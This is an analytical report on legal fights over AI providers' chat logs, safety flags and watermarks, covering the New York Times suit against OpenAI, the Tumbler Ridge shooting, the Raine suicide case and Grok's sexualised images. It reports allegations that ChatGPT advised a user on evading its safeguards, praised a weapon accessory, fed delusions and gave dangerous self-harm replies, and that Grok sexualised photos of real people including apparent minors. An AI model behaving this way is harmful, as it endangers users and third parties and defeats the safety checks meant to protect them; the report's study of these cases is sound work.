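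In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI objected to producing the whole sample of 20 million logs and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers and produce those. The publishers said OpenAI was going back on a deal, which OpenAI denied. In her *Order* of November 7, Wang found that she did not need to resolve that dispute because production was appropriate either way. She noted that OpenAI had relied on the judge's sampling formula in Concord v. Anthropic to argue for a smaller sample, but had not explained why that judge's later order to produce the entire sample was not just as instructive.

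OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and also filed objections with Stein. Wang refused in early December. By then OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million logs, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had only ever meant to produce a handful. Wang wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had either intended to produce them and changed its mind, or had never intended to and had de-identified them as a discovery tactic or for some unknown reason. She thought neither explanation boded well. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026.

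### Why logs without the articles still mattered

In its objection filed with Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed. On its face this is a strong objection, because by that figure the Times's lawyers would get 20 million conversations when fewer than 2,000 were relevant to the claim.

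The judges based their answer on OpenAI's own defence, fair use. This doctrine allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. A large random sample of conversations shows what people use ChatGPT for and whether they use it in place of a newspaper, even though a single conversation about a soup recipe reveals nothing about the Times.

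The full sample also lets the publishers calculate what share of the logs contain matches. If OpenAI had produced only the matches from a search it had chosen itself, the publishers could have counted them but not checked how many the search had missed.

OpenAI's later use of the sample tends to support the judges. OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4, that its expert found only 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. It could not have calculated that rate without the supposedly irrelevant conversations.

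OpenAI also objected on privacy grounds. In December OpenAI (2025) told Stein that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportional. The publishers dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang considered de-identification and a protective order sufficient protection.

Stein agreed that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an appeals court decision about the disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein distinguished that case because the government had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully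 keep them. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, so Wang was free to reject OpenAI's offer to search the logs and produce only the matches, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports she did.

The point about voluntary disclosure is weaker than it looks, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described an unusual job in a small town. The protective order probably protects such a user more than de-identification does, since OpenAI says the access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

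### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, while its objection was still before Stein. The News Plaintiffs (2026) later said that an AI tool had applied more than 19 billion redactions to the logs they received. At a hearing on January 15, Wang put this at more than a thousand per log, based on a count of 15.4 million logs. She called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", explained that it had augmented an AI redaction tool. Wang replied that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

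A week later, with only about a week of fact discovery left, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say that many of the remaining redactions cover their own names and web domains, which makes it harder to search the logs for their articles. This may not have been deliberate, since a tool designed to remove people's names will also remove reporters' bylines unless it is configured to keep them. But a search that relies on the removed names will find too few matches, which helps OpenAI in this case.

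When de-identifying the logs, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to err on the side of removing too much, because it had promised its users that it would protect their privacy. As a defendant, it also had a reason to make the logs hard to use, and the redactions look much the same under either motive.

### The 88 million earlier logs

OpenAI had prepared other logs besides the 20 million. According to the publishers, an internal programme called Project Giraffe studied how often OpenAI's models repeated copyrighted text and helped develop a filter to block such output. They date the work to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched. By June 2023, they say, OpenAI had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations for the programme and removed personal details from them. The publishers also learned of a further 10 million.

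The publishers asked for the 78 million at the end of January 2026, a few days after Monaco testified at a deposition as OpenAI's representative. OpenAI objected that these copies were incomplete and unrepresentative. It argued that they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample, and that everything in them was also logged in the source it used for that sample. On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She did not rule on the publishers' request for sanctions.

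OpenAI was right that nobody should treat the 88 million logs as a random sample of ChatGPT use. They are valuable because they are older. A working filter reduces the number of copied passages in later logs, so finding out what the model did without it requires earlier ones. However, the publishers say that neither collection in the 88 million contains conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages to answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation). That is a large gap, and the publishers still depend mainly on the 20 million logs for evidence about articles that ChatGPT took from the web in this way.

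In May 2026 the publishers asked whether a dataset named in some of OpenAI's files was the 78 million collection. OpenAI said that it was, and that it had been available to the publishers on an inspection computer since April 2025. So OpenAI had spent weeks opposing, partly on privacy grounds, the release of data it now said the publishers already had. The publishers suspect concealment. Another possibility is that OpenAI's lawyers did not know what was on the computer, which would make dishonesty less likely but would still suggest that the company had a poor grasp of its own records.

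### The sanctions motion

Wang found that Monaco had been inadequately prepared for his first deposition and that repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyers had frustrated the questioning. She ordered a second deposition, which took place on April 8. The News Plaintiffs based much of their motion for sanctions, filed on July 9, 2026, on his testimony at the second deposition. Their account of it is an allegation, and the public version of the motion redacts many of the passages of testimony they rely on.

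The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed evidence or made it inaccessible. OpenAI keeps logs in searchable form for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The publishers had wanted it to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing them. Instead, they say, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs, and deleted billions of consumer chats because users had erased them or had turned off chat history. They also say deletions continued after the order of May 13, 2025.

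Compression differs from deletion, though, because OpenAI could restore a compressed chat at some cost. Once a chat has been deleted, nobody can establish whether it contained an article.

The publishers also allege that some of the logs chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI put others in their place. They count more than a million of these replacements, or 5% of the sample. In January 2026, OpenAI's lawyers disclosed that it had replaced another 731,402 logs because of a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, or more than two million logs "of its own choosing". The figures visible in the motion add up to at least 8.7%, since 731,402 is 3.7% of the 20 million logs in the sample. The public version of the motion doesn't show how OpenAI picked the replacements, and a random draw from the surviving logs would be far less worrying than a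 non-random selection. The publishers' expert says the resulting sample under-represents conversations that used live web pages. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to the sample when it was drawn up, outsiders could have detected each substitution themselves.

The publishers' angriest charge is that OpenAI hid its ability to search its own data. In March 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had no tool that could search for the publishers' intellectual property. In May, Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and that even a proof of concept would take substantial engineering time. The publishers say that in April 2026 he admitted that OpenAI could search output logs, and that Project Giraffe had built tools to search training data and to de-identify and evaluate conversations. OpenAI had also searched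 its API logs, soon after the Times sued, for the examples of copying attached to the complaint.

The publishers want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose. They also want Wang to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and repetition of their articles, bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, instruct the jury about these findings, and award the publishers their costs. They would still like to use the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works, not as a representative set.

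### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in mid-August, accusing the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest and most complex productions in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the publishers had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events. Microsoft also opposed the motion, warning of "significant spillover prejudice", according to Whitford's *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* (2026). A jury that had to accept as fact that ChatGPT systematically repeats news articles might well hold it against both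 defendants.

In its earlier letters and filings, OpenAI maintained that it could not search all its outputs for any piece of training data. Testing an existing collection is a much smaller job than searching tens of billions of compressed records. OpenAI told Wang that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question from the publishers', though it admitted that the two were closely related. In the autumn of 2025 it also openly offered to search the 20 million logs itself, which makes it less likely that it was trying to hide its ability to search logs.

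This distinction fits OpenAI's claim about searching everything. It fits less well with Monaco's May 2025 declaration, which referred to searching any "large dataset" of decompressed logs, a fair description of Giraffe's 78 million. In August 2025 Monaco also told the court that 20 million records was far more than he had ever de-identified with a particular software tool. That could be literally true if OpenAI had used other software, or other people, for the 78 million, but it would still have given the judge a false idea of how new the task was.

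The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI tried to obey the preservation order. In May 2025 OpenAI told Wang that it was "taking the steps it can" despite many engineering problems. The publishers say Monaco's testimony amounts to an admission that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and did nothing. If accurate, this is the most damaging fact in the motion, but it is a paraphrase by the publishers' lawyers, and the testimony itself is blacked out.

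OpenAI, in turn, accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's extensive use of OpenAI's models. It also disputes an earlier charge, which the publishers repeat in the motion, that its engineers erased the publishers' search results from an inspection computer in November 2024. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times needed only to run the searches again.

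No ruling on the motion could be found as of early December 2026. OpenAI's running list of events in the case includes an October order in its favour on another matter but no decision on sanctions.

### How much could the replacements matter?

Some of the logs in the original sample had disappeared, and OpenAI replaced them with random draws from those that survived. The effect of this depends on whether the missing logs were typical. Suppose an expert finds 2,000 relevant conversations in the final sample of 20 million, or 0.01%. That figure would tend to be lower than the rate in the original sample if the missing logs were more likely to be relevant than the surviving ones.

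If the missing logs were typical, losing them hardly matters. A million typical logs would have contained about 100 relevant ones, and a million random replacements would contain about 100 others. The replacements might change the total by a few dozen, but random sampling could already shift it by nearly 90 in either direction. Without replacements, the expert would still find about 1,900 relevant logs in 19 million, the same rate.

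If people were more likely to delete relevant chats, the original sample would have contained more relevant logs than the sample with replacements. Let *f* be the share of the sample that OpenAI replaced, and *k* be how many times as likely a missing log was to be relevant as a surviving one. The original sample would then have contained about 2,000 × (1 + *f*(*k* − 1)) relevant logs.

| How likely a missing log was to be relevant | Original count if OpenAI replaced 5% | Original count if OpenAI replaced 10% |
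|---|---|---|
| Never relevant | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| As likely as a surviving log | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 times as likely | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| 20 times as likely | 3,900 | 5,800 |

So a 10% substitution could hide nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations, but only if the missing logs were very unusual. It could also make the count slightly too high, if people mostly deleted chats unrelated to the news. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

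In the actual case, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying. If OpenAI had replaced 10% of the sample, and the missing logs were 20 times as likely as the rest to contain such copying, the original sample would have contained about 70 instances. For it to have contained 2,000, the missing logs would have to be more than 800 times as likely to contain copying. The substitutions could therefore make OpenAI's figure wrong by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to conceal routine copying of news articles by ChatGPT.

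By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts also found low rates, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%, and the longest passages they or OpenAI's expert identified were 29 and 43 words. The lowest rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so at least some of these rates must have a different denominator, and they are not directly comparable.

The count of 24 is not conclusive, however. With so few cases, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 15 to 36. The count covers verbatim copying, so it would not include close paraphrases, and the redactions may have hidden some matches. Even at a rate of 0.00012%, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances.

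The 5% to 10% figure also leaves out conversations that users had deleted before OpenAI drew the sample. If those conversations differed from the ones that remained, the original sample was biased even before OpenAI replaced any logs. Wang raised this problem with her example of the reader behind the paywall, and it could be much larger than the problem of the substitutions.

The loss in one category can also be proportionally larger than the overall figure. Suppose 2 million of the sampled chats used live web pages, and 500,000 of the missing logs came from that group. OpenAI would have replaced only a small part of the whole sample, yet about a quarter of the evidence on web retrieval would be gone. The publishers allege something of this kind, but the public version of their motion redacts the figures that would show how serious it was.

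The experts also tested the models directly, which does not depend on which records OpenAI kept. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in the more than 68,000 outputs. When he used prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles, ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of their content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that the public cannot use, and by OpenAI's account extracted part of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. The logs still matter because such tests can establish what a model is capable of but not what users received.

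### What a judge can do about lost logs

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for the litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it through further discovery. The remedies depend on what the judge finds.

| Finding | What the judge may do | Possible result in this case |
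|---|---|---|
| The loss harmed nobody's case | Nothing under this rule | OpenAI may use the sample freely |
| Prejudice: the loss harmed the other side's case | Take measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm | OpenAI may not present the sample as representative |
| Intent to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the party at fault | The jury may assume that the deleted chats contained the publishers' articles |

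The main issue is intent. The publishers must show that OpenAI more likely than not meant to keep the logs from them, and even serious carelessness is not enough. They ask Wang to infer intent from OpenAI's continued deletions together with its denials that it could search the logs. Intent will be difficult to prove for chats that users deleted under a policy older than the lawsuit. It would be easier to prove for logs that OpenAI knew were in the sample and let disappear anyway, although failing to switch off an automatic process might still be only negligence.

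Each category of log raises a different problem under the rule. A log that OpenAI can decompress isn't lost. A random replacement may make up for a missing log in a count of how often something happens, but not if the missing conversation was itself an infringement the publishers wanted to prove. OpenAI's general duty to save new deletions ended on September 26, 2025, nearly three months before it produced the sample, but it should still have kept the logs it had agreed to use as evidence.

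The publishers rely on Rule 37(b) as well as Rule 37(e). Rule 37(b) lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, including by treating a fact as proved or barring evidence. It doesn't require intent to deprive, so whether OpenAI ignored the May 13 order matters a great deal. The official commentary on Rule 37(e) warns judges against using the milder remedies for prejudice to impose what the rule reserves for intentional loss. A finding that ChatGPT's copying was "substantial and systematic", if based on prejudice alone, would come close to doing so. It would also be in tension with the very low rates of verbatim copying that OpenAI attributes to the publishers' own experts.

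A narrower order would be easier to defend. Wang could bar OpenAI from presenting rates from the sample as representative while leaving both sides free to use individual conversations. That would still hurt OpenAI, which has asked Stein to decide the case in its favour without a trial and relies partly on the figure of 24 instances in 20 million conversations.

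## Provider records in cases about death, violence and sexual images

The news publishers want OpenAI's logs so they can show what ChatGPT produced and how often. People who sue over a suicide or a shooting usually also need to show what the company knew. They may already have the conversation from a phone or laptop, and it may show that a chatbot gave terrible advice, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company noticed. To find out, plaintiffs need the company's safety flags and whatever the staff wrote after reading them.

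Many of these plaintiffs allege negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Their case is stronger if the company had some warning of the danger, which lawyers call notice. A flag is evidence of notice, but how strong that evidence is depends on what happened next. A classifier may give a message a high score and nobody looks at it, or a reviewer may read the whole conversation and urge a manager to call the police. A company can reasonably argue that a score in a database isn't the same as a person knowing about the danger, but it will have a harder time arguing that it had no way to find out.

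### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police and that management decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the Journal also reported that her activity had not met the criteria for an imminent threat.

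The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. People who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The government of British Columbia sued later that month. The plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI has admitted.

| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
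|---|---|---|
| Automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" | An injured girl's lawyers, in an April complaint | Accepts that the chats were concerning enough for a ban |
| Its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The plaintiffs | Disputes their account of its internal decisions |
| Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman approved | The September plaintiffs | Denies that Lehane took part or that public relations played any role |
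| The attacker opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT | OpenAI | Says it learned of this account only after the shooting |
| OpenAI did not alert the police to the banned account before the shooting | Both sides | Altman has apologised for it |

One of the September complaints makes the claim about Lehane, who is not a defendant, "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but cannot yet prove. So the most serious allegation is the least documented, and the chats cannot show whether it is true. The plaintiffs would need the investigators' case notes, their messages to managers and some record of who made the decision, all of which OpenAI holds.

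Any flags on the second account could matter as much as those on the first. If OpenAI's software flagged that account too, the company had another warning, whether or not a person read it. If the software flagged nothing, OpenAI could more easily deny knowledge but would find it harder to defend its safeguards. The account's metadata might also show whether OpenAI could have linked it to the banned one, for example through a shared device.

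The decision not to call the police is hard to judge without knowing how OpenAI handled similar accounts. Suppose its investigators recommend calling the police about 200 accounts a year. If managers approve 190 of those, refusing this one was unusual and needs explaining. If they approve only 20, the refusal was routine. That would make a special motive less likely in this case, but the policy would look much worse. A court could find out which is closer to the truth only by asking for records of the other cases, which involve people who are not part of the lawsuit and mostly never hurt anyone.

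### The order to unseal the chats

OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the attacker's chats, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. Weichel (2026) reported her announcement of the lawsuit in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. In September and November, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it reported were extracts from the chats, in which ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory that the attacker had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards.

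By early November, the two sides were arguing over whether the public could see the logs in the court's files, which OpenAI and Altman wanted sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California refused to seal the logs as a whole and ordered their release on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

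American court files are normally open, so OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access. Corley found that it had not. OpenAI cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for a seal. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and in more than a month no person or body there had claimed a privacy interest. She also thought a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported so many of the conversations.

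OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley rejected this argument because OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act can never cover a chatbot. She was deciding a request to seal, on which OpenAI had the burden of persuasion. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and another judge could reach a different result after fuller argument about the Act's definitions. Even if the Act does cover ChatGPT, it restricts disclosure by service providers, so applying it to papers already in a court's files would require a further argument. Plaintiffs who face the same objection will still cite her decision.

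The plaintiffs had asked for some redactions. Corley agreed to withhold conversations with tactical or operational guidance on weapons and explosives, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley wrote that ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

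*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives a somewhat different timetable. According to Faisal, the plaintiffs will file amended complaints on December 8 that quote the chats at length, while the parties are still arguing about redactions to the complete logs. If that is right, the public will first read the passages the plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable, and it may not settle where the trial will be. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The records about policing, schools and the attacker's treatment are there. But OpenAI, which is based in California, made the decision not to report her, and Sharma gave that as the province's reason for suing in California.

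### The flag counts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August and built much of their case on numbers from his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press, they alleged in their complaint that 377 messages were flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By their lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

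The family's lawyers use these figures to argue that OpenAI could see what was happening and did nothing. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* says the teen's decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". The lawyers also argue, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

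What the scores prove depends on where they came from. The Raines filed their complaint before discovery, when they would not normally have had OpenAI's internal scores. Their lawyers may have run Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the 377 flags show what OpenAI's technology could detect, which is good evidence that better safeguards were possible, but they do not show that OpenAI's live system raised those flags while Adam was alive. To prove that, the family would need OpenAI's own records showing when each message was scored and what the system did in response.

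The threshold for human review also matters. Of the flagged messages, 196, more than half, scored 50% or less. A company that sent all of these to a human reviewer would probably overwhelm its staff with harmless messages, such as song lyrics and homework about *Romeo and Juliet*. The 23 messages that scored above 90% are much harder to dismiss, and so is the accumulation of flags in one account. A system that scores each message separately can miss a danger that is obvious to anyone who reads a month of messages together.

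The count of mentions is weaker evidence because it doesn't distinguish replies that encourage suicide from replies that urge someone to call a suicide helpline. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions could include many of both.

The amended complaint also links Adam's decline to OpenAI's February 2025 change to its rules on self-harm. The lawyers say that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that the number of messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose about tenfold, and the share of messages about self-harm may hardly have changed. That would weaken the inference that the new rules drew him towards the subject, though the rise in total use fits the family's broader claim that ChatGPT kept him talking. The argument about notice would still hold, because the increase in alarming messages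 gave OpenAI more chances to act.

OpenAI used the same conversations in its defence. In November 2025 it argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also claimed he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

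Both sets of numbers could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have recommended help a hundred times and still given dangerous answers in between. Neither total shows which kind of reply came at the worst moments. To find that out, someone would have to set out the conversation in order, with the scores and any interventions beside each message.

### Who chooses the excerpts

OpenAI says the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal and says it limited how much sensitive material it quoted in public. OpenAI has decent reasons for doing this when the user is a teenager who has died, but it also lets the company tell the public that ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times without showing how.

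Every lawyer quotes selectively, and a complaint that printed thousands of messages would be unreadable, so the other side needs to be able to check the selection. The Raines found Adam's chats on his phone, so they can answer OpenAI's excerpts with their own, and a judge can compare both with the full transcript.

Suzanne Adams's estate, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of withholding logs of her son's ChatGPT conversations, including those from his last days. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fed, killed her and himself in August 2025. The estate's lawyers could quote from some of his conversations because he had posted videos of them online. When the estate sued in December 2025, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegation about the logs.

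Soelberg presumably posted the conversations that he thought proved him right, so his videos are likely to over-represent replies that agreed with him. The full logs, which only OpenAI can check for now, would help OpenAI if ChatGPT told him on other days to see a doctor, and would help his mother's estate if it said something worse about her.

OpenAI relied on a complete chat history in Raine, allegedly refused one to the Adams estate, and tried to keep one sealed in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A legal difference between the cases would explain much of this. Adam Raine's parents sued partly on his behalf, whereas neither the Adams estate nor the Tumbler Ridge victims represent the person who wrote the chats. OpenAI also asked for secrecy in Raine, even though it thought the transcript helped it. The cases are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI produces full transcripts when they help it and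 withholds them when they don't. A better test would be a case in which a user's own estate asks for chats that look bad for the company.

California has coordinated many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, as OpenAI has acknowledged. One judge could therefore set a common rule for what OpenAI must produce, such as the full account history, including its flags, before either side quotes from it.

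### Knowledge of a pattern

State governments have to prove broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. Much of the evidence Bernard and Hendrix describe comes from outside the logs, including warnings from whistleblowers, safeguards that users could easily bypass, and OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

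Dated weekly totals of the minors OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm would help the states prove such a case much more than one teenager's flags would. The states would also need to show who received the totals and what the company was telling parents at the time. A reassuring statement in March would be much more damaging if a February report had shown a sharp rise in flags.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is some 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, and many were probably suicidal before they used it. But after publishing it, OpenAI could hardly argue that it thought such conversations were extremely rare, though a competitor that had never counted them could still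 try to.

Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT. In a civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Grok's sexualised images

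Outsiders could measure much more in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it posted so many of its images publicly. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photos of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone leaves a margin of about 20% either way, or a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The estimate is also uncertain because it is often hard to tell a person's age from a picture.

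The public posts could not show what xAI knew. In mid-January 2026, Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. That doesn't directly contradict the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without showing nudity. Testing his statement would require xAI's internal records, such as user complaints, classifier scores and any warnings from staff. Outsiders also could not count the images people made privately in Grok's own app. They could not count the requests Grok refused either, which is one reason some researchers want providers to log refusals.

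On January 8, 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. Later that month it opened a formal investigation. A retention order stops a company from deleting records while officials decide what to ask for, but it doesn't give anyone access to them. The Commission issued this one about two weeks after the images began to spread, whereas in the news publishers' case more than sixteen months passed between the first lawsuit and Judge Wang's order to keep ChatGPT's logs. Unless the Commission extends the order to X, anyone who needs the material after 2026 will have to rely on some other duty to preserve it.

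American plaintiffs also need xAI's records to establish what its system produced, before they can ask what the company knew. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee filed a proposed class action against xAI, alleging that someone had used its technology to turn ordinary photos of them into sexual images. At least some of the images allegedly came from another company's app that ran on xAI's models. Finding such an image on a suspect's phone doesn't prove which system made it. The app company's records might link the suspect to a request, and xAI's log might link that request to its model, but if either company has deleted its records, the connection may be impossible to prove.

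### The incentive not to flag

The argument that OpenAI could not have known of any danger is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases than in the Florida State University case, because OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker and its staff had read her chats. A company that did less checking would face a weaker case against it, at least on the question of knowledge.

A provider that drew this lesson could avoid knowing about harmful conversations without destroying any records. It could raise the score at which a conversation goes to a human reviewer, employ fewer reviewers, or send hard cases to its lawyers so that the discussion became privileged. It could also leave the flagged content with its customers, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. Each choice has respectable justifications, such as fewer false alarms or better privacy, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the company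 wanted to avoid knowing.

American law on child sexual abuse material creates a similar incentive. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it to a national clearing house and then preserve it for a year, but it has no general duty to look. A company could therefore avoid both obligations by not searching, but large platforms do search, and the clearing house receives tens of millions of reports a year. Congress has helped by shielding companies from most claims over how they report. The example suggests that fear of what they might find doesn't always stop companies from searching, at least where no respectable company wants the material on its servers.

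Courts can also discourage companies from staying ignorant by asking what they should have known. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of his profession, must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. No settled rule extends this duty to chatbot companies, which don't examine their users and have far more of them than a therapist has patients. If courts did extend it, a provider that had switched off its classifiers would gain little by arguing that nothing had been flagged.

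Evidence law already protects some safety work. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents plaintiffs from using an improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make it. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since Tumbler Ridge, and it could invoke this rule if the plaintiffs presented the changes as an admission of negligence. The rule doesn't cover warnings recorded before the harm. Extending it to these warnings would encourage companies to record more of them, but would also exclude the best evidence of what the companies knew.

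Liability could also make providers report too much. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the company's teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. A company that feared being sued over every attacker it missed could protect itself by reporting anyone with a high score, including novelists and frightened teenagers. Police would then have to find the real threats in a much longer list, with less information than the company had.

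## What a watermark can prove, and who holds the key

A watermark is part of the content itself, unlike the logs and flags in these lawsuits, so it can outlast the provider's own records. If xAI's models put a durable mark in every image, for example, the Tennessee teenagers might be able to connect the pictures to xAI even if xAI and the app company had both deleted their records. But finding the mark would usually require the provider's key.

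### Counting green words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to pick a token at random. A text watermark works by influencing that pick.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model chooses each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The model will therefore tend to choose a green token when several would do equally well, but the bonus makes almost no difference when only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

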